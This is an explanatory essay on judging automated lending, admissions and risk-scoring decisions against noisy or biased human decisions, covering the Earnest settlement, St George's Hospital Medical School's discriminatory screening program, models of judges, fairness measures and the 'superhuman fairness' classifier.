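# Noisy human decisions as the benchmark for automated decisions, and what happens when the humans are biased or ill-intentioned

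## What it means to measure a machine against human decisions

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use software to make or recommend decisions about people. The developers of that software usually have records of thousands of similar cases decided by loan officers, recruiters, judges or doctors. They build the system from those records, test it against them, or both. A *demonstrator* is a person whose past decisions a system learns from or is compared with. The *human benchmark* is the level of performance and fairness that the demonstrators reached, used as the standard for the machine. This standard is sensible if the demonstrators meant well and their mistakes were mostly random, but sometimes neither condition holds.

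For example, Earnest Operations, a US company that makes and refinances private student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that it denies. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's underwriters could until 2018 override a model's recommendation on whether to lend and at what rate. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no written rule for weighing them and no set practice for recording exceptions. An underwriter could give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different decisions, and internal messages discussed the biases of individual underwriters. The office alleges that Earnest then designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The office's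 press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes models trained on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions", which is a little broader than the legal document's allegation that people chose the refinancing model's variables at their own discretion.

A lender can use files like these in several ways. It can train a model to predict what an underwriter would have decided, as Earnest is alleged to have done with its later model. It can instead train a model to predict repayment, but the underwriters' decisions still determine whose repayment it can observe, because only people who got a loan can repay it or default. Whichever it trains on, the lender can also compare the model with the underwriters and switch to the model if it does better. Lenders often use the same files for all of these purposes at once, and an objection to one use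 may not apply to another. Underwriters may be too inconsistent to be worth copying, for example, but that inconsistency makes them easy to outperform.

### Noise, bias and motive

*Noise* is random inconsistency in decisions that favours no group on average. *Bias* is systematic error in one direction, here usually against a group of people. Suppose two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, each have a 10% chance of defaulting. Five loan officers estimate the risk at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16% for the applicant from group A, and at 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21% for the applicant from group B. The officers disagree equally in both cases, but their average is 10% for the first applicant, which is correct, and 15% for the second. Averaging has removed the noise and left a bias of five percentage points. If a hundred such officers judged independently, their average would have almost no random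 error, but it would still be about 15% for the applicant from group B.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, co-author of *Noise*, gave the general rule in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The mean squared error is therefore 0 + 18 = 18 for the applicant from group A and 25 + 18 = 43 for the applicant from group B.

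A model trained to copy the officers does roughly the same averaging. Nothing in an application predicts which officer will pick it up, so the model's output is near the typical judgment for similar applicants. If the data include group membership, or something correlated with it such as a postcode, the model learns the five points too.

Noise can be large without anyone noticing. At an insurance company Kahneman describes, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but they differed by about 55%. He recommends a noise audit, in which everyone who does the job judges the same realistic case and the auditor measures how much their answers vary. The auditor does not need to know the right answer. Bias is harder to measure. An auditor can send officers the same application under two different names, and a difference in the risk figures they give would reveal unequal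 treatment, but somebody has to know the true risk to tell which figure is wrong.

This arithmetic does not take motive into account. An honest officer can misread a payslip, and such errors are mostly random. But honest people can also err consistently in one direction. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer who judges workers by their punctuality in a city where poorer people, many of them immigrants, live further out and arrive late because of traffic. An officer may also be prejudiced without noticing it, asking some applicants harder questions, finding more problems, and taking those problems as confirmation. An *ill-intentioned demonstrator* wants a group to do worse or corrupts the data on purpose. The unaware officer and the hostile one may leave identical refusals, so we cannot tell them apart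 from the refusals alone. But the hostile officer has a reason to hide the pattern, for example by entering a false ground for refusal, which makes every other column in the file suspect too.

### Outcomes, labels and the cases nobody can check

In lending, the *decision* is to approve or refuse a loan, and the *outcome* is the later repayment or default. A *label* is the recorded value that developers train a system to predict. They have to choose whether the label is the outcome, the officer's decision, or a mixture, such as a "good customer" flag that a branch manager sets after looking at the repayments. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) is hopeful on the whole about algorithms in government, but he warns that discrimination can enter through what an algorithm is meant to predict as well as through its inputs.

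*Ground truth* is the label that evaluators treat as correct when they score decisions, whether or not it is correct. If a lender scores a model by how often it agrees with the loan officers, the officers are right by definition. The model can at best tie with them, and it loses points whenever it corrects one of their mistakes.

Scoring the machine by repayment avoids that circularity, but repayment is recorded only for people whose loans a human approved. Outcomes that appear in the data only for people a human chose are called *selective labels*. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant comes back only if a judge released the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the problem as a graduate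 student consulting for a microlending company. He could check the machine's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and a repayment record existed, but not where it was more lenient, because there was no loan to track.

Some invented numbers show how much this can hide. Officers approve 60 of 100 applicants, and 6 of the 60 default. A machine would refuse 10 of those 60, including 3 of the defaulters. It therefore avoids 3 bad loans and turns away 7 good payers, which makes 4 more mistakes than the officers if both kinds count the same. The machine would also approve 15 of the 40 people whom the officers refused. If all 15 would have defaulted, the machine makes 19 more mistakes than the officers. If all 15 would have repaid, it makes 11 fewer. D'Amour gives the width of this range as

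(1 + ℓ) × P(human refuses and machine approves),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good payer relative to the cost of a default. Here that is 2 × 0.15, or 30 mistakes per hundred applicants, and the range runs from a clear win for the machine to a clear loss.

Looking at approved applicants who seem similar on paper may not fill the gap, because the officers may have acted on *unobservables*, facts they saw that are missing from the data, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment. If so, the 15 differ from their look-alikes in ways that nobody can correct for. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), narrow the range but do not eliminate it, using a randomised trial in which people decide some cases with the machine's advice and some without.

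### Three measures that pull against each other

A *fairness measure* is a number for how differently a set of decisions treats two groups, and lower is better. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) uses three common ones, each written as a gap. The table below gives loan officers' decisions on 200 invented applicants. It assumes we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender normally wouldn't.

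| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Group B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

*Demographic parity* asks for equal approval rates:

gap = |P(approved, given A) − P(approved, given B)| = |0.68 − 0.50| = 0.18.

*Equalized odds* asks that people who would behave the same way have the same chance of approval, whichever group they belong to. The gap is the larger of two differences:

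- among those who would repay, |P(approved, given repay and A) − P(approved, given repay and B)| = |64/80 − 40/50| = 0
- among those who would default, |P(approved, given default and A) − P(approved, given default and B)| = |4/20 − 10/50| = 0

So the gap is 0. *Predictive rate parity* turns the question round and asks that a decision carry the same information in both groups. Again the larger difference counts:

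- among the approved, |P(repay, given approved and A) − P(repay, given approved and B)| = |64/68 − 40/50| = 0.14
- among the refused, |P(repay, given refused and A) − P(repay, given refused and B)| = |16/32 − 10/50| = 0.30

That makes the gap 0.30. A real lender could calculate only the demographic parity gap directly from its files, because the other two require the outcomes of people who never got a loan.

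The gaps generally cannot all be zero, because the groups differ in how many members would repay: 80 in group A and 50 in group B. If the error rates are equal, the groups have different approval rates and different mixes of good and bad payers among both the approved and the rejected. Equalizing either the approval rates or the mixes makes the error rates unequal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put part of this constraint into one equation:

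FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In lending, suppose two groups differ in the share of people who would repay (p), but the share of approved applicants who repay (PPV) is the same in both. The groups must then also differ in the share of defaulters who get a loan (FPR), the share of good payers who don't (FNR), or both. Her own example was COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with data on 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the score's error rates were worse for Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the defendants it rated high-risk went on to reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Both were right about the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

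Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can mean the same thing in both groups, and also have the same average in both groups for people with the same outcome, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They add that the same conflict arises when people assign the scores. Even perfect prediction would not guarantee demographic parity. If a lender approved exactly the good payers in the table, the two groups' approval rates would still differ by 0.30.

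### Why people make the bar

Anyone who wants to call a set of decisions fair therefore has to say how much of one gap to accept in exchange for less of another, and how much accuracy to give up. People disagree about these trade-offs, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Using human decisions as the benchmark is a way to avoid it. Memarrast and colleagues, who call the choice of trade-off "a daunting task", propose a classifier trained to beat the human decisions it learns from on every measure at once. This comparison relies on *Pareto dominance*, in which one set of decisions dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

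| Decisions on the 200 applicants | Error rate | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Officers with 18 more approvals in group B | 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A machine | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the officers equalise approval rates by accepting 18 more people from group B, including all ten good payers they had refused. Two figures improve and two get worse, so someone has to choose between the old policy and the new one. The machine in the last row approves 72 good payers and 6 defaulters in group A, and 45 and 15 in group B. It dominates the officers' original decisions, regardless of how much demographic parity is worth. This holds only for the four columns in the table. The machine lends to 21 people who default, while the officers originally lent to 14, so it would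 no longer dominate if bad loans were added as a fifth column.

Human decisions are also the practical benchmark, because if an agency rejects an imperfect machine, the cases go back to the people who were deciding them before. Coglianese and Lai (2022) therefore say in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the question for public administration is which will work better, "human algorithms or digital ones", not whether either is perfect. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, people often still make the final decision when the stakes are high, so a fair comparison may have to include people who have the machine's advice as well as people working alone.

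Outperforming poor human decisions doesn't show that a machine's decisions are good. Suppose the officers had refused 30 of the 50 good payers in group B. A machine that refused 25 of them would be an improvement, but half of the group's good payers would still go without a loan. Coglianese and Lai's argument still holds, since five more people get a loan they can repay. The problem is more serious for the argument about trade-offs, because copying the officers' balance between accuracy and fairness makes sense only if they were aiming for a good one. Memarrast and colleagues concede that if the demonstrators had other aims, a system could outperform them on every measure and still not be fair enough.

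The Massachusetts settlement holds Earnest's underwriting models to a legal standard, rather than to how well the underwriters used to do. Earnest must test the models every year, and again after events such as a model update, for compliance with anti-discrimination and fair-lending law.

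## St George's Hospital Medical School: a program tuned to match its selectors

Around 1980, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year. Staff read the forms and invited roughly a quarter of applicants to interview. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most rejected applicants were turned down before the interview stage. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, wrote a computer program to do this first reading. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, explains that the program was meant to save work and to remove inconsistencies between selectors, which are a form of noise.

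Franglen analysed how his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules that turned each form into a score, and adjusted the rules until the scores matched the panel's gradings. By 1979 the correlation was 90–95%, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

Franglen wrote and tuned the program by hand, though later accounts can give the impression that it learned from data by itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, for example, describes a system that "used past admission data to select potential students". Franglen did tell colleagues that the program's rules came from data on earlier admissions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, but he turned those data into rules himself. This matters because the national application form had no question about race. The program deduced race from surname and place of birth, and sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian".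 Somebody had to write that step and decide how many points it was worth, whereas a modern learning system can pick up a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

The program could penalize an applicant 15 points for having a non-European name, and it penalized women three points on average. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act, later found that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

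### What 90–95% agreement can hide

In 1979 the program and the selectors assessed the same applicants separately. Administrators understandably took the high agreement as proof that the program could replace the panel. The school would have had to wait years to see which students became good doctors, and would never have known about the applicants it rejected. If the selectors were sound and the aim was to get the same decisions with less work, agreement was the obvious thing to measure. The 5–10% disagreement could look like the inconsistency that Franglen wanted to remove.

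But this test treated the panel's gradings as the ground truth. Suppose the panel interviews 500 of 2,000 applicants and turns down 60 others only because of their sex or origin. A program that copies every one of the panel's decisions agrees with it 100% of the time. A second program copies everything except the discrimination. It selects those 60 people for interview and, because there are only 500 places, rejects 60 whom the panel would have interviewed. It disagrees with the panel on 120 of the 2,000 applicants, so its agreement is 94%.

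The discriminatory program therefore scores higher on this test than the fair one. The test is also too coarse to distinguish them in practice, since 94% is within the range St George's accepted as a success. Even a program that rejected every applicant would have matched the panel's decisions 75% of the time.

Lowry and Macpherson reject the argument that the penalties reflected something relevant, such as a poor command of English, because everyone who applied on the national form would have had good English.

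### How the bias came out

Several people at the school knew about the penalties before outsiders did. Some staff had worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review found rules that used name and birthplace. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules had only a marginal effect. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who ran the program, raised the matter with his line manager, who told him to keep it confidential. The manager was anxious to keep it from Joe Collier, a senior lecturer known for his interest in racial discrimination.

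Collier found out anyway. According to his own account, *A Racist Episode*, he walked past Evans's open door in November 1986 and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, which gave 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans said that the first version would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports. Franglen came into the room during the conversation and, when Collier told him the program was illegal, replied, "It used to be worse".

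The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission published its report in February 1988. Four days later a minister confirmed in Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission could have served a formal notice ordering the school to stop discriminating, but decided not to. St George's tried to trace people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

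The Commission's recommendations addressed the staff as much as the program. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias. The Commission said that everyone involved in selection should find out what such a program contains and be trained in the risk of discrimination, and that nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, even though the program had used race against applicants. Without that information, nobody could compare how different groups fared.

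### A better record than other schools

St George's compared well with other London medical schools. Collier and Burke had earlier counted the names of students taking final examinations at 11 of these schools between 1982 and 1984. About 12% of the names at St George's were non-European, against 5% at Westminster Medical School and 16% at the Royal Free. An inspector who used Westminster as the human benchmark would have passed St George's easily. Lowry and Macpherson find the comparison "more worrying than reassuring", because it raises the question of what was happening at the other schools.

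A medical degree took about five years, so most of these students had started by 1979, before the program took over the screening. The 12% is therefore mainly a result of the human selectors' choices. The selectors whom Franglen copied were discriminating even though they were doing better than many of their peers on the one figure available.

That figure was a poor measure in any case, because it leaves out who applied. Suppose 20% of applicants to St George's had non-European names, but only 5% of applicants to Westminster did. St George's would then have admitted these applicants at little more than half the rate of everyone else, while Westminster would have admitted both groups at the same rate. The real shares were unknown, which is why the Commission wanted the question on the form.

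### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Good research supported Franglen's hope that a consistent program would improve on inconsistent people. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression, a weighted sum of the 11 scores that matched that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the regressions.

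Goldberg then checked both against the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When he built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

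The explanation is in an equation that psychologists use to break a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

accuracy of the model = G × Re

Re measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the judge's weighted sum tracks that best one. Rs measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's own ratings, and would be 1 for a judge who always applied the same weights. C covers anything the judge gets right that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination.

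The model sets Rs to 1, which removes the judge's inconsistency, and gives up C, the judge's special insight. In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08, so the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the judge, inconsistency cuts this to 0.24, and special insight adds back only about 0.05. Modelling helps when there is inconsistency to remove, but averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists already removes most of it. This average reached an accuracy of 0.35, slightly better than a model of it at 0.33.

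The equation also shows what was wrong with the test at St George's. Franglen raised the correlation between program and panel to 90–95%. That correlation corresponds to Rs, which measures how well a formula reproduces the judges' decisions. Nobody at the school measured G, which reflects whether the judges gave the right weight to the right things. Among Goldberg's psychologists, Rs was unrelated to accuracy.

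Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, put Goldberg's result beside four others. One was his own 1971 study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where he compared the admissions committee's ratings with the marks out of five that faculty later gave the students. He and Bernard Corrigan also tried two cruder formulas. One gave every piece of information equal weight. The other used random weights, and they fixed only the direction, so that a better exam grade, say, always counted in an applicant's favour. The figures are average correlations with the later result:

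| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values set by a formula in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

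The models of the judges outperformed the judges every time. But random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better, so the judges' particular weights were not worth copying. The judges' contribution was knowing which facts to consider and whether each should count for or against. This is troubling for a case like St George's, because the panel's prejudice lay in those same choices when it considered a surname and counted it against the applicant.

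The Oregon committee's 0.19 is weak evidence because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students, as the committee kept changing its rating scale. The later result was also a human opinion, that of the faculty, so any prejudice the committee shared with them would have counted as accuracy. Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of them 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some lopsided financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat the loan officers they were based on.

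*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled studies of this kind and again found that models of judges did better than the judges. The advantage was larger in studies that scored decisions against an objective result than in those that used a subjective result or a test score.

### What the model keeps

None of this removes bias. Write a selector's score for an applicant as

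score = m + b × g + e

where m is what the rest of the form is worth, g is 1 for an applicant with a non-European name and 0 for anyone else, b is the average penalty for such a name, and e is random error that averages zero. A model fitted to many such scores gives

model's score = m + b × g

Like averaging the loan officers' estimates, this removes the random error but keeps the bias. If half the selectors add 30 points for a non-European name and the other half add none, b is 15, and the model adds 15 points to every such applicant's score. The more prejudiced the selectors are, the worse the model treats the group. This pattern is known as *bias inheritance*, and researchers studying New York police stops have since proved it for systems trained on human decisions.

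This was foreseeable 14 years before Franglen finished his program. In a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser expected models of judges to be more consistent than the judges, and so somewhat more accurate. But they warned that the method would not help if the judges had "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information".

Applying a biased penalty consistently can increase the harm to applicants near the cut-off, while reducing it for much stronger ones. Suppose that applicants scoring below 30 get an interview, and that the panel's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points (both numbers are invented). Collier's white male applicant, at 19, would get past the panel 86% of the time. With 15 points added for a non-European name, he would be at 34 and would still get past it 34% of the time. The program would always interview him without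 the penalty and never with it. A stronger applicant at 5 points would go up to 20 with the penalty. The program would still interview him, whereas the panel would turn him away 16% of the time.

It also made the discrimination much easier to prove. With a panel this noisy, two gradings of the same form would often differ by 10 points or more, so a gap of 18 between a white man and a non-white woman could have been chance. The program gave the same form the same score every time, so Collier only needed to change two answers on one application.

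## Superhuman fairness: a classifier trained to beat its demonstrators on every measure

Franglen's program and Goldberg's regressions were built to reproduce human decisions, so they kept any bias the judges shared. Memarrast and colleagues instead train their classifier on recorded outcomes and use the demonstrators' decisions only to set the scores it should beat. A demonstrator who treats two groups very differently gets a poor fairness score, which is easy to beat, and training does not reward the classifier for copying that demonstrator's decisions.

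Memarrast and colleagues have in mind a group of people with different ideas of fairness who make decisions together and sometimes get them wrong. They aim to produce decisions that everyone involved would prefer to the human ones, as often as possible. Asking each person which trade-off between accuracy and fairness they prefer would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide how much each preference counts. They accept that their approach is a fallback. If people can agree on a trade-off, a classifier built for it should do better.

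### From cursor movements to fair decisions

The technique comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of people doing it. Most methods aim to match or beat the average demonstration, so a few clumsy demonstrations lower the target. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proposed trying to beat every demonstration on every measure. Clumsy demonstrations then have little effect, because the machine soon beats them by a wide margin.

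In a test of this approach, 20 people each moved a computer cursor to a circle on a screen 300 times. Six measures covered position, speed and acceleration, both along the direct line to the circle and at right angles to that line. The learned movements were at least as good as 78% of the human ones on all six measures. A standard method, which treats the demonstrations as noisy attempts at a single goal, reached 50%. Removing the slowest human movements from the training data raised the standard method's figure to 72%.

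These were real human demonstrations, but the task was much simpler than lending or admissions because everyone wanted to reach the circle and it was clear whether they had.

### What counts as superhuman

A classifier is *gamma-superhuman* if

P(f_k(machine) ≤ f_k(demonstrator) for every measure k) ≥ γ.

Here f_k is the score on measure k, such as the error rate or the demographic parity gap, and lower is better. The probability is the share of demonstrators whom the machine equals or beats on every measure at once. Suppose three reviewers and a machine have decided the same cases, and we know the right answers:

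| | Error rate | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer B | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reviewer C | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Machine | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The machine beats A and C on both measures. It makes fewer errors than B but has a larger parity gap, so it beats only two of the three reviewers, and γ is 2/3. A and B each beat C on both measures, but neither beats the other, so no reviewer beats more than one colleague.

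The machine does better than A and C whatever weights people put on the measures. Its error rate is 0.06 lower than B's but its gap is 0.02 higher, so B's decisions are better for someone who gives the gap more than three times the weight of the error rate. γ counts only the comparisons in which the machine does better on every measure, so it leaves out B.

The guarantee covers only people whose concerns are reflected in the measures. Someone who objects to treating two similar applicants differently could still reasonably prefer reviewer A.

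### A penalty for not winning by enough

It is hard to train a classifier on γ directly, because γ changes in jumps. If the machine cut its parity gap from 0.08 to 0.07, it would still beat only A and C. γ would stay at 2/3 until the gap reached 0.06. Training works better with a quantity that responds to small improvements, and *subdominance* is such a quantity. For one measure and one demonstrator it is

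[α_k × (f_k(machine) − f_k(demonstrator)) + 1]₊

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. α_k is a positive number called the slope. The penalties for all measures are added up for each demonstrator, and the totals are averaged over the demonstrators.

If the machine only ties with a demonstrator on a measure, the penalty is 1. It falls to zero only when the machine wins by at least 1/α_k. With a slope of 20 on both measures, that margin is 0.05, and the example gives:

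| | Error penalty | Parity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 × (0.19 − 0.20) + 1 = 0.8 | 20 × (0.08 − 0.10) + 1 = 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Reviewer B | 20 × (0.19 − 0.25) + 1 = −0.2, so 0 | 20 × (0.08 − 0.06) + 1 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reviewer C | 20 × (0.19 − 0.30) + 1 = −1.2, so 0 | 20 × (0.08 − 0.15) + 1 = −0.4, so 0 | 0 |

A's penalty is as large as B's, even though the machine beats A, because it does so by less than the margin on both measures. Any demonstrator the machine fails to beat adds more than 1 to the sum, so the average penalty is never less than 1 − γ. Here the average penalty is 0.93 and 1 − γ is 0.33. Lowering the average penalty far enough therefore forces γ up.

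C, the worst reviewer, has no influence. If C's error rate were 0.50 instead of 0.30, every number in the last column would stay the same. C would affect a method that aimed at the reviewers' average, because including C raises the average error rate from 0.225 to 0.25 and the average gap from 0.08 to 0.103.

Training would favor cutting the parity gap over cutting the error rate, because two reviewers contribute a parity penalty and only one contributes an error penalty. Cutting the gap by 0.01 takes 0.4 off the sum of the penalties, while cutting the error rate by 0.01 takes off 0.2. A machine with an error rate of 0.20 and a gap of 0.06 would have a sum of 2.2 instead of 2.8. It would also tie with or beat all three reviewers on both measures, which raises γ to 1. In effect, training aims for the lowest error rate and the smallest parity gap found among the reviewers, even though these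 come from different reviewers.

### How training works

The example fixed the slopes at 20, but Memarrast and colleagues learn a separate slope for each measure. A high slope means a narrow margin and a steep penalty for missing it. The method chooses each slope to minimize the average penalty plus a small term that grows with the slope.

Ignoring that charge, the best slope for the error rate in the example is 100, which sets a margin of 0.01. The machine beats all three reviewers on errors, the closest by 0.01, so this margin removes the error penalty. On parity, the machine does worse than B, and a steeper slope increases the penalty for that. Any parity slope between about 14 and 50 gives the same lowest penalty.

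The full procedure is:

1. Collect many sets of human decisions, each covering a batch of cases, and give the classifier some starting weights.
2. For each batch, calculate the classifier's probability of a "yes" in every case, and draw a yes or no at random with that probability.
3. Score the classifier's draws and the human decisions on every measure, using the recorded outcomes.
4. For each measure, sort the human scores from best to worst, choose the slope and calculate the penalty.
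5. Change the weights so that draws with a low penalty become more likely.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Step 5 uses a technique from reinforcement learning called a policy gradient. A small change in the weights may flip one person's decision from no to yes, or may flip none, so the measures have no smooth slope to follow. The probabilities do change smoothly, and the method uses

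gradient of the expected penalty = expected value of (penalty × gradient of log P(decisions)).

After training, the classifier gives the more probable answer in each case instead of drawing at random.

Step 3 needs a correct outcome for every case, so selective labels are a problem here too.

When the slopes are learned, training stops improving any measure on which the machine is worse than the average demonstrator. The slope that minimises the penalty is then zero, so the penalty is 1 whatever the machine does. In the example, this would happen if the machine's parity gap rose above 0.103. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) use the same penalty for control tasks in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. To avoid this problem, they suggest either keeping the slopes above zero or starting from a machine that is already reasonably good.

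### How well the result should generalise

A machine that beats the reviewers in its training data might not beat the next reviewer. Memarrast and colleagues give a bound based on *support vectors*, which are the demonstrators whom the machine fails to beat by more than the margin on at least one measure. If there are N demonstrators, then on average

γ = 1 − (number of support vectors) / N.

With 50 demonstrators and 10 support vectors, the machine should dominate about 80% of new demonstrators. This estimate comes from leaving out one demonstrator and training again. If that person was not a support vector, they had no influence on the machine, so retraining gives the same machine, which still beats them, and only support vectors can cause a failure. In the three-reviewer example, A and B are support vectors, so the bound would be only 1/3, even if no better machine were possible.

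The bound assumes that new demonstrators come from the same population as the old ones. It also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer in the same case, and that training finds the lowest possible penalty. The achievable scores must also form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable combinations of scores is also achievable. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be unrealistic for complex models such as neural networks.

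The proof also has a gap when the slopes are learned. It relies on the total penalty having no false low points where training could get stuck, which is true for each measure separately but not for their sum. Take one machine with an error rate of 0.15 and a parity gap of 0.20, and another with 0.40 and 0.02. Each clearly beats all three reviewers on one measure and is worse than their average on the other, so each has an average penalty of 1. A machine halfway between them, at 0.275 and 0.11, is worse than average on both measures and has a penalty of 2. Training that moves in small steps may not get from one machine to the other. This problem doesn't arise with fixed slopes, because the penalty is then a convex function of the scores.

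### The tests on Adult and COMPAS

Memarrast and colleagues tested the method on two standard datasets. *Adult* has US census records for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are men and women. *COMPAS* covers 6,172 defendants from the Florida data that Chouldechova used. The task is to predict reoffending, and the groups are defined by race.

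The demonstrations in these tests came from existing fairness algorithms, not people. The researchers set aside half of each dataset for the final evaluation and randomly split the other half 50 times. For each split, they trained a fairness algorithm on one part and used its decisions about the other part as one demonstration. For Adult, they used a post-processing method, which adjusts a finished classifier's decisions, with demographic parity as the target. For COMPAS, they used a robust method, which trains a classifier to handle unfavourable data, with equalized odds as the target.

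They ran everything twice. In the noisy version, they randomly flipped 20% of the outcomes and 20% of the group memberships before the demonstrator algorithm learned from the data. The classifier was a logistic regression. The four measures were the error rate and the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive rate parity. The table gives the percentage of demonstrations that each method beat on all four:

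| Method | Adult, no added noise | Adult, 20% flipped | COMPAS, no added noise | COMPAS, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman fairness | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 16 | 86 | 100 | 80 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 0 | 66 | 100 | 88 |
| Weighted sum of error and all three gaps | 42 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Robust method for demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
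| Robust method for equalized odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best evidence for the method is its result on the Adult data without added noise. The post-processing algorithm for demographic parity made the demonstrations, and its own scores were close to their average. Superhuman fairness did better than this algorithm on all four measures. Its error rate was 0.211, compared with 0.212, and its demographic parity gap was 0.026, compared with 0.031. The large gains were in equalized odds (a gap of 0.007, compared with 0.220) and predictive rate parity (0.183, compared with 0.398), which the demonstrators were not designed to improve. Demonstrators designed to improve all four measures would probably be harder to beat.

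The COMPAS results are less impressive. Without added noise, both post-processing methods also beat every demonstration, and they did so with mostly better scores:

| COMPAS, no added noise | Error rate | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman fairness | 0.367 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 0.346 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.174 |
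| Post-processing for equalized odds | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.151 |

The demonstrators were weak here. The algorithm that produced them had an error rate of 0.45 when trained on all the training data. At the reoffending rates in Chouldechova's version of the data, predicting that nobody would reoffend gives a similar error rate. Once several methods beat all the demonstrators, γ cannot show which method is best.

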